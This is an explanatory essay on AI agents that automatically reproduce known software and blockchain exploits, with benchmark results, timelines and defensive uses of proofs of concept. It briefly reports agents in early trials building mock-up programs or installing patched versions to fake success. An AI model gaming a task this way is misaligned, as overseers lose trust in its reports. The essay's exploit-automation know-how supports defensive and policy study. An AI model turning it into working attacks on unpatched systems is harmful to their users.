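# The dual-use risk of automated exploit reproduction

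## What exploit reproduction is and why it is dual-use

Automated exploit reproduction is the use of software to recreate a known security flaw or attack in working form. An operator gives the tool a catalogue entry for the flaw, the fix that closed it, or the public record of a past theft. If the tool succeeds, it returns a runnable demonstration of the flaw. Most new tools of this kind use AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, look at the results and try again.

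People first reproduced exploits by hand, which was slow. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, mention an earlier project in which 43 people with security expertise spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory flaws in Linux, or roughly ten hours per flaw. Their tool, CVE-GENIE, attempts the whole job without human help. They built it because researchers need collections of real, runnable flaws to test scanners and fixes, and such collections are scarce. But a demonstration that convinces a maintainer may also help an attacker, so somebody has to decide what to release.

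### From report to installed fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make the software do something its owner does not allow. The definition in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) also requires some harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, such as an outsider reading secrets, altering data or taking down a service.

In a hypothetical case, photo shops and hospitals use a program called Lanternbox to convert pictures, and version 4.1 mishandles a certain kind of malformed file.

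| Date (2026) | Event | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | A researcher finds that a malformed picture crashes Lanternbox and sends the company a private report with the picture attached | Nothing |
| 4 March | The company acknowledges the report, and a few days later confirms the flaw and reserves a catalogue number | At most a number without details |
| 30 March | A developer adds the fix to the public source code | The changed lines |
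| 14 April | The company releases version 4.2, a security advisory and the catalogue entry | The kind of flaw, the affected versions and the remedy |
| 14 April | A photo shop installs version 4.2 | Nothing new |
| 9 September | A hospital installs version 4.2 in a maintenance window | Nothing new |

The sequence follows *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* by CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University: discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. The private period in March is the core of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainer first and publishes only after a fix or an agreed date.

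The picture that the researcher attached is a proof of concept (PoC), a runnable demonstration that the vulnerability exists. Maintainers want PoCs. In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners list a minimized PoC among the contents of an ideal report. They also advise companies to let the researcher check the fix before releasing it.

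The catalogue is called CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Authorized organizations, often the software's own makers, assign each entry its number. Under the CVE Program's current rules, they should publish the entry within 24 hours of disclosing the number and must do so within 72. The entry must name at least one affected product and give the type or cause of the flaw, if the organization can determine it. Staff of the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) then add severity scores and lists of affected products, though they now aim to do this only for a priority subset of entries.

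Ullah and colleagues point out that public vulnerability entries often lack the vulnerable code, the setup needed to run it, a working exploit and any way to confirm success. A reproduction tool supplies these missing parts. Advisories are meant to get administrators to update, and people often keep exploit code confidential for ethical reasons.

Before 2 March the Lanternbox flaw was a zero-day, meaning that the maintainers did not yet know about it. From 30 March it was an n-day, because the fix was public but many systems still lacked it. In the four weeks between, it was neither, because the company knew about the flaw but the public did not. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming publicly visible and a user's system being protected by it. The gap was 15 days for the photo shop and 163 days for the hospital.

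Definitions of the patch gap vary. Willis (2025), writing for Google's Project Zero security team, notes that many people measure it only from when the maker releases the update. Willis also describes an earlier delay, the "upstream patch gap", when the maker of a component has a fix but the companies that build products on that component have not yet adopted it. Whichever starting point is used, users are safe only after they install the update.

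The gap between a fix becoming public and users being protected can be long even where updating works well. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) looked at 18 security fixes for the Firefox browser in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, a study from the AI company Anthropic. The median time between a fix appearing in the public source code and its release to users was 19 days. With Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service for managing updates, a patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of enrolled devices, and the forced reboot comes on day 11. At the slow end, 3% of the encrypted sites among the web's top million were still vulnerable to Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in encryption software, almost two months after its disclosure.

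*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a published fix helps an attacker, who can compare the program before and after the fix to infer what was wrong. On 20 tasks, OpenAI's Codex agent produced working exploits for two when it had only the vulnerable program, and for five when it also had the patched one. Three extra successes is a small difference, but it is in the expected direction. It means that an attacker can start working on an exploit when the fix appears, which may be weeks before the advisory.

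### Known flaws, crashes and working exploits

Exploit reproduction starts from a flaw that someone else has found, unlike discovery, which involves searching a program without being told what is wrong with it. Because a pure reproduction tool finds no new flaws, it endangers only systems that have not yet installed a fix. A tool that discovers flaws also threatens fully updated systems.

However, agents that reproduce known flaws start with different amounts of information. In the worked example that Ullah and colleagues give for CVE-GENIE, the security advisory already contained a demonstration, so the agent mainly had to run it and confirm that it worked. Where no demonstration exists, the agent has to build one from the code and the fix. Wijayadi and colleagues gave their agents only the old and new compiled versions of a program, with no source code or description of the flaw, so the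 agents had to work out what the update had fixed. Some rejected their first finding as unsuitable and looked for another vulnerability in the older version, which is close to discovering new flaws. The assurance that a tool "only reproduces known flaws" is therefore of little use without knowing what information the tool needs to start.

A second confusion, between a crash and an exploit, probably distorts public claims about risk more than the first. The Lanternbox picture crashes the program. An exploit, which nobody in the story has built, would be a picture that ran the attacker's commands when the hospital's server opened it, exposing patient records. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) defines exploitation as turning a vulnerability, "which is not yet an attack", into concrete security impact such as unauthorized file access.

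*ExploitBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on heavily audited software, measures 16 capabilities separately, from reaching the faulty line of code, through causing a crash and gaining partial control of memory, to taking full control of the program. CyberGym, an older and much larger benchmark, mainly counts a crash as success. The same agent can therefore look much more capable on one test than on another.

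The newest figures show a wide gap between triggering a vulnerability and exploiting it. On CyberBinGym's 100 tasks, Codex running GPT-5.6 triggered the right vulnerability in 88 and exploited 20. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 triggered 85 and exploited six, and Kimi Code with Kimi K3 triggered 64 and exploited none. With standard hardening switched on (protections that compilers add to make exploitation harder), Codex repeated only two of its 20 exploits. Xiao and colleagues found a narrower gap with a stronger model. Claude Mythos Preview turned 14 of the 18 Firefox fixes into crashes and eight into exploits, although it was attacking only the browser's JavaScript engine. Treating Codex's 88% reproduction rate as its exploitation rate would overstate the latter by a factor of more than four, and that factor changes with the model and the target.

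A crash can itself be harmful, for example if the program runs a hospital's scanner queue. For that reason, the CVE Program counts lost availability as a security impact. Ullah and colleagues call their worked example an exploit, though it only makes a text-processing library stop with an error. Xiao and colleagues describe the crash as one of the hardest steps toward an exploit, since it proves that the attacker has located the flaw and can trigger it on demand.

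In decentralized finance (financial services that run as programs on a blockchain), reproducing an attack is nearly the same as building an exploit, because a replay that shows the money leaving is already most of one. *TxRay* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that starts from the record of an attack and replays the attack on a private copy of the chain.

To attack a real victim with an exploit, an attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, which explains how the agency catalogues flaws that attackers use, does not count a published PoC as exploitation, though it grants that publishing one can raise the likelihood of attack. It also uses "PoC" in a stronger sense, for code that would allow exploitation when someone runs it, so the term alone does not show whether the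 code could be used in an attack. The standard severity score makes a similar distinction, with the levels "unreported", "proof-of-concept" and "attacked" in CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity*. Publishing the first demonstration of a flaw is enough to end its "unreported" status, even if no one ever uses the code.

### What the tools hand over

CVE-GENIE produces a structured summary of the flaw, a rebuilt vulnerable environment, a runnable demonstration, and a verifier that checks whether the demonstration worked. TxRay's output is similar, but has a report on the cause of the attack instead of the summary. Different people want each of these outputs, and attackers are much more interested in some than in others.

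The written explanation, which analysts call a postmortem, is for people who must act before they fully understand what has happened. On 3 November 2025, thieves began draining Balancer, a decentralized exchange. Monitors raised alerts within minutes, but the earliest analyses blamed access controls when the fault was in rounding. A correct account of the mechanism came 2 hours and 44 minutes after the first malicious transactions, and similar deployments stayed exposed in the meantime. A postmortem helps the operator of a similar system decide whether to shut it down, but a copycat thief could also use it to pick the next target.

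A test environment is an isolated copy of the vulnerable software in the right version and configuration. Teachers, makers of scanning tools, and maintainers who need to see the flaw happen all want one. These environments are tedious to build. In one trial on 60 vulnerabilities, the best model that Ullah and colleagues tried set up 32 correctly. An attacker can practise in a test environment, which saves time but does not itself compromise any system.

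The runnable demonstration is the contested part. A maintainer uses it to confirm that a reported vulnerability is real, and a security team uses it to check whether its own systems are exposed. If it does more than cause a crash, it may also give an attacker code they would otherwise have to write.

The automatic checker is dual-use, although it looks the most harmless. Xiao and colleagues ran each candidate PoC against the old and the patched program and accepted it only if it crashed the old one but not the patched one. A maintainer can use the same comparison to test whether a fix holds, and benchmark builders need it for accurate scores. But an agent that improves by trial and error needs a signal that an attempt has succeeded, and a checker provides one whether or not the person running the agent is a defender.

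### Why the problem is one of dual use

A technology is dual-use when it serves both legitimate and harmful ends without modification. ExploitGym (Wang et al.) calls exploitation "inherently dual-use". Defenders use it to judge how severe a flaw is, decide which patches come first and check that protections work, but the same ability lowers the expertise an attacker needs. TxRay (Wang et al.), in a one-sentence paragraph on dual use, calls automated exploit reproduction "a double-edged sword: it can accelerate both researchers and attackers".

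It is hard to make exploit reproduction less useful to attackers without also making it less useful to researchers, because both need exploits that work reliably. A demonstration that fails half the time is a poor test of a fix and a poor tool for an attack. But as users install the fix, an n-day exploit becomes less useful to attackers while keeping much of its value to researchers. On 31 March, a Lanternbox exploit would have threatened every user of the program. By 10 September, the hospital was safe, and the code's value to someone building a test collection had hardly changed.

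A tool's developers are the first to decide whether to release it. Ullah and colleagues noted that others often keep exploit code confidential, but they published their framework, CVE-GENIE, along with its source code, the reproduced vulnerabilities and the full logs of their agents. Next, a university or company can insist on its own review before its researchers release anything. Conference reviewers can press for complete code so that others can check a result, or ask what harm the code might do. Code-hosting sites such as GitHub, which hosts CVE-GENIE's results, decide whether the material stays up.

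AI companies have a different kind of control because they decide who can use their models and with which safeguards. Anthropic wrote the Firefox study, employed its researchers and made the model they used. The main experiments in ExploitGym and CyberBinGym ran under trusted-access programs, with the models' safeguards disabled for the researchers. Someone who downloads a tool built on such a model does not automatically get the same access, and a company can change what a published tool can do by tightening the model's safeguards.

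## Establishing what a reproduction tool can do

Published success rates for reproduction tools range from about 20% to more than 90%. TxRay reproduced 92% of the blockchain attacks in its main test, and CVE-GENIE reproduced 51% of the catalogued vulnerabilities in its test. The best agent in a 2025 study of web applications had a success rate of 22.5%. Much of this spread probably comes from differences between the tasks. A blockchain keeps a complete public record of every theft, so TxRay starts from an attack that has already worked. CVE-GENIE may start from a few sentences describing the vulnerability, and it has to install the vulnerable program itself. The rates also depend on what the researchers counted as success, how many attempts they allowed and which model they used.

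### Starting from a recorded attack

TxRay needs only a transaction's identifier and the name of the blockchain that recorded it. Wang and colleagues tested it without news reports or analysts' comments and with its web search switched off. The tool handles attacks that any outsider could have carried out with public information, which the researchers call "anyone-can-take" opportunities. It does not cover thefts that depended on stolen keys, phishing or insiders.

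Six agents share the work. One collects the public record around the transaction, a second drafts an explanation of the cause, and a third checks the draft for gaps and sends it back if it finds any. Once the explanation passes, a fourth turns it into conditions that a faithful replay must meet, such as the victim's pool of money shrinking while the attacker's holdings grow. The remaining two write the PoC and run it on a private copy of the blockchain, and it goes back for revision if it doesn't meet the conditions.

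For the main test, Wang and colleagues took 120 incidents dated October 2024 to November 2025 from DeFiHackLabs, a community collection of reproduced attacks. They removed six that were out of scope and ran TxRay once on each of the other 114. Two professional blockchain security researchers reviewed the results and accepted the explanation in 105 cases, and in all 105 the tool had also produced a working PoC. The median cost and time were $3.16 and 29 minutes for the explanation, and $1.25 and 11 minutes for the PoC.

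TxRay's nine failures had four causes. In two cases, the starting transaction showed the thief collecting the money, and TxRay could not find the earlier step that had triggered the flaw. One of these was the Balancer theft, which human analysts also misread at first. In three cases, the tool wrongly identified ordinary fees or market movements as the attack. In two others, it could not decode the raw transaction data, and in the last two it had the evidence but failed to identify how the attack worked.

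DeFiHackLabs consists of attacks that somebody has already managed to reproduce, so the 92% may be too high for attacks in general.

TxRay's PoCs do more than replay the original theft. An automated evaluator, whose verdicts two of the authors confirmed on a sample of 20, found that 103 of the 105 avoided the thief's addresses, compared with 77 of the PoCs that DeFiHackLabs held for the same incidents. Fewer avoided copying specific values from the attack, with 53 from TxRay and 14 from DeFiHackLabs. Wang and colleagues treat these properties as marks of quality because they reflect an understanding of the flaw, but these properties also make a PoC easier for a stranger to reuse.

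*From Transactions to Exploits* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a second tool, TRACEXP, which is designed to produce a PoC from the same kind of record without explaining the flaw. TRACEXP cuts the recorded transaction down to the attacker's part, translates the machine-level steps into readable pseudocode and has a language model turn that into a program. A PoC succeeds if running it yields the attacker's gains from the original theft. The average case took a little over four minutes and cost $0.07, about a sixtieth of the combined cost of TxRay's two stages.

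In their abstract, Su and colleagues report PoCs for 93% of incidents, "with 58.78% being directly verifiable". The second figure is a share of the programs that compiled, not of all incidents. Of 321 attacks, 300 yielded readable code. Of those 300 programs, 279 compiled, and 164 of the 279 (58.78%) reproduced the attack. TRACEXP therefore succeeded on 51% of all 321 attacks.

Of the programs that compiled, 115 did not reproduce the attack. Going by the percentages in the paper, 69 failed because the public reports had left out transactions in which the attacker prepared the theft. TxRay searches for such transactions itself, which may explain part of its higher rate and cost. In 23 cases, the service that supplied blockchain data returned errors, so those failures are weak evidence about the method. The language model could not repair the code in the remaining 23.

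Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Su and colleagues anonymously submitted 33 of TRACEXP's PoCs to a DeFiHackLabs contest, all for attacks that previously had no PoC. These submissions made up 38% of the community's contributions in August 2025 and earned a $900 bounty.

### How fast a theft becomes a working PoC

Speed matters for release as well, because a PoC is most dangerous while similar systems are still exposed. From 1 December 2025 to 31 January 2026, Wang and colleagues connected TxRay to a monitor that watched security accounts on X for reports of new attacks. The monitor passed on 24 incidents, and TxRay correctly rejected the four that were out of scope. Of the other 20, it correctly explained 17 and produced a working PoC for each.

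The tool missed one of the 20 attacks and gave the wrong cause for two others, including the $26.4 million Truebit theft, the largest loss of the 20. It still completed a PoC for both, so a completed PoC does not prove that the tool's explanation is right.

The median time to a PoC was 59 minutes, apparently measured from when the monitor handed over the transaction. The handover happened a median of four minutes after the public alert.

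A theft of about $97,000 from PRXVTai, a crypto project, shows the order of events. The security firm CertiK raised the alarm.

| Time on 1 January 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:06 | CertiK posts an alert about suspicious transactions, without naming the cause |
| 09:14 | TxRay receives the transaction |
| 09:44 | TxRay completes its explanation of the cause |
| 09:52 | TxRay completes a working PoC |
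| 11:13 | CertiK posts its own explanation |

Whoever was running the tool had a working copy of the attack 81 minutes before the first correct public explanation.

Wang and colleagues made the same comparison for every eligible incident in which the first alert gave no cause. A human expert posted a correct explanation in response to the alert in 13 of them. TxRay finished its explanation before the expert in ten of the 13, and was right in eight of those ten. Its lead in those eight ranged from 57 minutes to more than two days, and the PoC was also ready before the expert's post each time. The experts were first in the other three incidents, by at most 15 minutes.

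The comparison is an imperfect test of whether the tool is faster than experts. It covers only replies to the alert and posts quoting it, so an expert who had told the victim privately or published elsewhere would look slow. In three of the eight incidents, the expert reply came from an account that appears to belong to Liyi Zhou, one of TxRay's authors. Still, the times show that the tool can deliver a PoC within about an hour, often before the public has an explanation.

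The researchers also tested how much of this performance came from TxRay's design. A simpler version with one agent, much shorter instructions and the same access to data correctly explained five of the 20 attacks, while the full tool correctly explained 17. Anyone deciding whether to release the tool can use that difference as a rough measure of what it added to the bare model at the time.

Wang and colleagues then examined whether TxRay could imitate attacks. They tested it on the Ethereum blockchain, where a transaction can be visible to others before it takes effect. Existing programs copy profitable pending transactions and redirect the proceeds. A thief can use such a program to rob another thief, and a rescuer can use one to take the money first and return it to the victim. The researchers compared TxRay with two earlier systems of this kind, APE and STING, on 32 attacks from August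 2021 to July 2022. TxRay produced a working PoC for all 32. STING had covered 27, and APE had covered 10 of the 29 for which results existed.

All 32 attacks behind the perfect score took place before the model's training data ended, so, as the paper acknowledges, the model may have read about them. The evaluation could not use newer attacks because the code of APE and STING is not public. Based on the model's reasoning, the paper concludes that the model worked from the blockchain evidence, but inspecting that reasoning cannot rule out that memory helped.

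TxRay would have been far too slow to copy these attacks as they happened, unless something had held up the original transactions. A new Ethereum block appears about every 12 seconds, and an imitator has to act before the original transaction goes through. TxRay's median time of 59 minutes spans about 300 blocks. Even the quickest runs in the main test took about three minutes for the explanation and two for the PoC.

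TRACEXP comes closer, typically taking about three seconds to process the record and 104 seconds to write and test the code, or roughly nine blocks in total. That is still too slow to beat the original thief, but a faster model could shorten it. This time limit doesn't apply to a copycat who wants to attack a similar project, who has as long as that project stays exposed.

### Starting from a catalogue entry

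Most software leaves no public record of attacks, so a tool that starts from a CVE entry has to rebuild the vulnerable program before it can demonstrate an attack. CVE-GENIE first downloads the affected version and whatever the entry links to, such as the fix or an advisory. Its agents then install the program in a virtual machine and write a PoC and a verifier for it. Other agents review each step, partly to catch shortcuts. In early trials, the models sometimes built a mock-up of the program and worked on that instead, or installed the latest version rather than the vulnerable one.

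In *CVE-Genie* (2026), the conference version of the study, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues ran the tool on 841 entries from June 2024 to May 2025 whose source code was public. Each entry got up to three attempts, with a cap of $5 and 45 minutes. CVE-GENIE reproduced 428, at an average cost of $2.77 per entry. If that average includes the failures, each success cost about $5.40.

The tool did best on flaws that make a program hang or run out of resources. It reproduced 79% of one such type, in which crafted text overwhelms a pattern search. It reproduced 52% of SQL injection flaws, where an attacker's input reaches a database as a command, and 18% of flaws in desktop applications. Memory-safety flaws, which take much more work to exploit, made up only 3% of the entries. The 51% figure therefore describes mainly web applications and code libraries, and it counts both demonstrations that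 expose data and those that only stop a program.

Of the 413 failures, 198 ran out of money or time on all three attempts. Another seven needed Windows or macOS features that the test machine lacked. In other cases, the installation instructions were on websites that the offline machine could not reach. Many of these entries might have been reproducible with more money or a different machine, so a failure in this test is only weak evidence that such tools cannot reproduce the flaw.

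*A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher success rate for its tool, Cve2PoC. One part of the tool plans an attack from the CVE description and the code, and a second writes and runs the PoC. If the PoC fails, a third part decides whether to fix it or rethink the plan. Cve2PoC succeeded on 82.9% of 387 flaws in JavaScript packages and on 54.3% of 230 flaws in Go, JavaScript and Python programs.

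Its setup was easier than CVE-GENIE's because JavaScript packages usually need little installation and the second set of flaws came with ready-made test environments. Its weak point was path traversal, in which an attacker reads files outside the permitted folder. It reached 46.2% on these flaws, while CAI, an existing security agent, reached 71.2%. Liu and colleagues think CAI's specialised security tools explain the difference.

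The paper's most important result for the question of release may be its comparison of models. The main runs used DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model. On a sample of 100 flaws, the paper also compared OpenAI's cloud-hosted GPT-5.2 with two small open-weight models running on a local workstation. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 77%, Qwen3-Coder-30B on 68% and GPT-OSS-20B on 66%. The smallest model took about ten times as long as GPT-5.2, but its reported average of 17 minutes exceeds the paper's limit of ten minutes per flaw, so the timings should be treated with some caution. A provider could have cut off access to GPT-5.2 but not to the two models that ran locally.

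An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), gave agents a much harder job. It tested 20 existing agents on three flaws, then ran the best three, each with three different models, on 80 flaws in web applications. In the full task, the agent received the source code and the CVE description and had to do everything else, including starting the application. The best combination succeeded on 22.5% of the flaws within three attempts, and no combination exceeded 13.8% on the first attempt.

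The researchers also tested the stages separately, giving the agents expert answers to the earlier ones. Agents often wrote code that looked like an attack and ran properly but didn't trigger the flaw. Even when the best combination was given the flaw's exact location, 70% of its PoCs ran without errors but only 21.3% triggered the flaw.

Two obstacles account for much of this. Many web applications need a database and several other services to work together, and the agents often failed to set them up. Many flaws can also be reached only after logging in. The researchers did not let the agents use browsers, so the agents could not log in as a person would, and performance fell by more than a third when their login information was incomplete. The best combination reproduced 63% of one type of flaw found in JavaScript libraries, 8% of the flaws that let an attacker run code on the server, and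 none of the SQL injections.

### How to read a success rate

The five results look like this side by side.

| Tool or study | What the tool received | What counted as success | Result | Main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TxRay | The transaction that carried out the attack | A replay that meets the tool's conditions, with an explanation that experts accept | 105 of 114 (92%), one attempt | GPT-5.1 |
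| TRACEXP | The transaction that carried out the attack | A replay that yields the attacker's original gains | 164 of 321 (51%) | GPT-5 |
| CVE-GENIE | A CVE number and the material its entry links to | A sign specific to the flaw, checked by a generated verifier and a reviewing agent | 428 of 841 (51%), up to three attempts | o3 and o4-mini |
| Cve2PoC | A description and the code, often with a ready environment | Approval by the tool's own checker, which is partly a language model | 82.9% of 387 and 54.3% of 230 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
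| Web study | Source code and a description | Manual confirmation that the PoC triggers the flaw | 22.5% of 80, up to three attempts | Claude Sonnet 4 |

An agent's success rate can depend heavily on which flaws it is tested on. For comparison with Cve2PoC, Liu and colleagues ran OpenHands, a general software agent, with the same model on both of their collections. It succeeded on 55.8% of the JavaScript packages and 22.2% of the mixed programs. A developer who published only the first figure would make the agent look more than twice as capable as the second figure suggests.

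Ullah and colleagues checked 100 of CVE-GENIE's verdicts by hand. All 50 reported successes were real, though a sample this small cannot rule out an error rate of a few per cent. Of the 50 reported failures, 12 were correct PoCs that the reviewing agents had wrongly rejected. If the same share holds for all 413 failures, about 100 of them were successes, and the true success rate was about 63% rather than the reported 51%. These errors also matter for safety, because a PoC that the tool labels a failure may still work.

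Cve2PoC's figure rests on weaker checks. Its checker first tests whether the program ran to the end, then searches the output for success messages and other evidence, and uses a language model to judge unclear cases. The tool writes those success messages into the PoC, so a PoC might print one even if the exploit failed. Liu and colleagues mention comparing the vulnerable and fixed versions of a program, which would catch many such errors, but none of the three layers in their detailed description of the checker includes this comparison. Three security professionals later rated 100 of the PoCs for readability, reusability and professionalism, but they were not asked to confirm that the code worked.

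The same paper gives a reason to be cautious about scores for competing tools. Liu and colleagues measured PoCGen, another tool for JavaScript packages, at 7.8%, but they also cite a 77% success rate for it on packages of the same kind. The tenfold gap suggests that the model, the setup or the checker did not suit PoCGen, and that the low score is a poor measure of what the tool can do. Developers have more reason to get the best out of their own tool than out of a rival's.

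In CVE-GENIE's large test, entries without a PoC made up 49% of the total and 46% of the successes. By these rounded figures, the tool succeeded on about 54% of entries with a PoC and 48% of those without, a surprisingly small difference. The difference was much larger for some types of flaw, such as those that let an attacker bypass a login, where the success rate was 100% with a PoC and 36% without.

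Ullah and colleagues also took 15 flaws that CVE-GENIE reproduced reliably and withheld parts of the information. The tool reproduced 11 of them without the advisory and its PoC, 10 without the fix, and 9 when it had only the short catalogue description. These were easy cases with three attempts each, and differences of one or two out of 15 mean little. Still, leaving the PoC out of the advisory would not have prevented most of these reproductions.

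A model may already know the answer to a test, because flaws and attacks often have published explanations that it could have learned in training. The cleanest remedy is to test on events from after the training data ends. The training data of CVE-GENIE's models ended in May 2024, and its test entries began in June. In TxRay's main test, the training data ended at the end of September 2024, and the test events began at the start of October. TxRay's imitation test lacked this protection. Cve2PoC's test on JavaScript packages very probably lacked it too, because that collection has been public since 2023, along with working exploits. On a sample from the collection, success rates were 27% to 44% for flaws from 2017 and 75% to 100% for flaws from 2019 to 2021. Liu and colleagues suspect that training data explains part of this pattern.

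However, exposure to a flaw in training data does not guarantee success. Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data ends in January 2025, according to Ullah and colleagues, so it could have included descriptions of some of the flaws in the web study, several of which are from 2024. The model still had the lowest success rate with each of the three agents.

Published results can be out of date because academic publication is slow compared with AI development. When CVE-GENIE's results appeared at a conference in November 2026, the o3 and o4-mini models it used were already several generations old. Ullah and colleagues had concluded that a model on its own cannot do this work, because o3 reproduced none of 15 flaws when given the whole job as a single agent. General coding agents running newer models have since triggered most of the flaws in CyberBinGym. Those agents did not have to start from a bare CVE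 entry, so the results are not directly comparable, but the earlier conclusion is no longer a safe basis for decisions.

Anyone who downloads a reproduction tool can try it with a newer model, although that model may refuse the work. To find out what the tool can do when it is released, its developers would have to rerun it with current models. A success rate they measured in 2025 is probably too low.

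## Estimating what defenders gain

Defenders benefit most from a working exploit when they have something to check, such as a patch or a doubtful vulnerability report. For several other purposes, a correct explanation or a detection rule is enough, and both are usually less useful to an attacker than a working exploit.

| Defensive use | What the defender needs | When a working exploit helps |
|---|---|---|
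| Checking that a fix works | A PoC that triggers the flaw | When the flaw causes no crash or other visible error |
| Writing and testing detection rules | The requests and commands an attack uses, then logs of an attack | Someone has to run it once to record the logs |
| Sorting real flaws from false reports | A PoC that shows the claimed effect | When the claim concerns stolen data or unauthorized access |
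| Deciding what to patch first | Knowledge of whether a PoC or an attack exists | When defenders want to test their own systems |
| Finding other systems with the same flaw | A correct explanation | As a check on the explanation |
| Building test sets for security tools | Runnable demonstrations, test environments and checkers | When the tools have to withstand complete attacks |

### Checking that a fix works

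The obvious way to test a patch is to run the original PoC again. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), a guide from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, recommends this for patches that AI agents write, along with ordinary tests and human review. If the flaw crashes a program, the PoC only has to cause the crash, but if it lets a stranger log in as an administrator, the PoC has to demonstrate the login, which makes it close to a real attack.

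A PoC that stops working after a patch doesn't prove that the flaw is fixed. *PoCo* (2025) points out that an exploit needs only one path to the flaw, while a correct fix has to block every path. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) warns that a patch can pass every PoC replay and still leave the flaw reachable by another path. *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (2026), which covers fixes carried over to older versions, counts a repair as fully validated only if it blocks the PoC and passes the developers' own test, because a repair can do one without the other.

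A broken test environment can also make a PoC fail. The repair tool in *P2Patch* (2026) has a third verdict, "inconclusive", so that a timeout or failed build does not count as a successful repair. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) adds a check that undoes the fix to see whether the PoC works again. All 23 of its machine-written patches passed, but 12 of the 23 flaws came from two exercises rather than independent software, and the agent reported the results itself.

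Sometimes the PoC is at fault. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026), an audit of PoCs made with language models, tested 30 of them against builds that were supposed to contain the fix. In 20 cases, the sign of the flaw still appeared. Some of those builds had no real fix, so their results are little evidence about the PoC. In other cases, the PoC was plainly useless as a test. One PoC for the encryption library OpenSSL skipped the real flaw and passed an empty value to a function, which crashed the patched version too. A maintainer relying on it would have concluded that a good fix had failed.

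### Writing and testing detection rules

A detection rule is a pattern that matches signs of an attack in a system's logs. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (Shoaib, Suh and colleagues, 2026) presents Encore, a tool that writes such rules from a public proof-of-concept exploit without running it. Encore reads the code to find the requests and commands the exploit would send, then works out the traces they would leave on the victim's machine.

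In attack logs for 45 CVEs, most of them in web applications, Encore's rules detected attacks on 43. A rule recognised the exploit itself for only 12 of these. For the rest, the rules matched requests that ordinary users may also send to the vulnerable part of the application. On 27,081 harmless requests, the stricter rules raised no alerts, while the looser ones produced 9,113 leads for an analyst to investigate.

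The CVE descriptions alone did not contain enough information to write these rules. Of the 136 specific values in the rules, such as file names and web addresses, only five appeared in the descriptions. Somebody therefore has to read the exploit's code, but one trusted team could do that and publish only the rules. A rule reveals where the flaw is and sometimes part of the attack, but much less than a working exploit does.

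For 33 of the 45 CVEs, a PoC was public before any of three widely used collections had a rule, by a median of 22 days. Encore could remove most of that delay because it processes a typical PoC in about a second. But attackers could read the same PoCs in the meantime, so the delay is not in itself an argument for publishing them.

*RuleForge* (Montiel, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal Amazon Web Services system that generates rules from the structured templates of Nuclei, an open-source scanner, rather than from PoC code. The system's validation step cut false positives by 67% compared with synthetic tests alone. But the templates are not necessarily a harmless substitute for exploits, since Shoaib and colleagues found that Nuclei's community templates exploited six of their targets from start to finish.

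Defenders need a record of an attack to test a detection rule. Splunk, a company that makes log-analysis software, publishes such records and tests its own rules on them. Someone has to run an exploit to create the logs, but others can then use the logs without it. Shoaib and colleagues used Splunk's logs for 33 CVEs without seeing the code that produced them.

### Sorting real flaws from false reports

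Maintainers receive more reports of flaws than they can check, and automated scanners add many false ones. *AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could confirm which reports were real by exploiting the reported flaws.

Their tool, AXE, receives roughly what a scanner would report: the suspected type of flaw and the lines of code concerned. It also gets the source code and a running copy of the application. One agent plans an attack, a second looks up details in the code, and a third sends requests to the running copy. A separate test then checks for a real effect, such as a stolen file or an altered database. If the test finds none, the planner revises its approach and tries again, up to five times. After a success, AXE writes up the PoC with instructions.

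AXE exploited 12 of 40 critical flaws in web applications (30%) when it had five runs at each. Without the report and the source code, it exploited four, the same number as two existing agents that also worked without them. A single agent with all of AXE's information exploited seven. When the researchers followed AXE's instructions in a fresh environment, 11 of the 12 proof-of-concept exploits worked.

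The 30% figure is a dated measure of ability because AXE ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On the other hand, AXE probably started with better information than a scanner would provide, because the researchers had located each flaw by hand using patches, advisories and public exploits.

The researchers also tested AXE on real scanner warnings for Letta, an open-source platform for AI agents. The scanner had raised 122 warnings, and they gave AXE the nine about code that the program loads or runs dynamically. AXE built exploits from four of them. Three confirmed a known flaw, and the fourth revealed another that had no public advisory but was no longer in the latest version. The researchers inspected the other five by hand and found no way for an outsider to exploit them.

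A maintainer could thus have concentrated on four warnings instead of nine, after about eight minutes of running time per warning. However, this result comes from one program and a handful of warnings. The study did not measure whether anyone at Letta changed a decision, and the maintainer the researchers contacted had not replied when they submitted the paper.

When the tool fails to confirm a report, Sajadi and colleagues would keep it in the queue for a person to review. Czarniak recommends discarding an AI agent's finding if its PoC fails in a sandbox, to save staff time. On AXE's benchmark, where every flaw was real, this policy would have discarded 28 of 40 critical flaws. Newer models would lead it to discard fewer, and the policy is easier to defend for findings that an agent produces in bulk than for a report from a researcher. But AXE often failed because it misunderstood what a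 flaw allowed, and such a failure is not evidence that the flaw isn't real.

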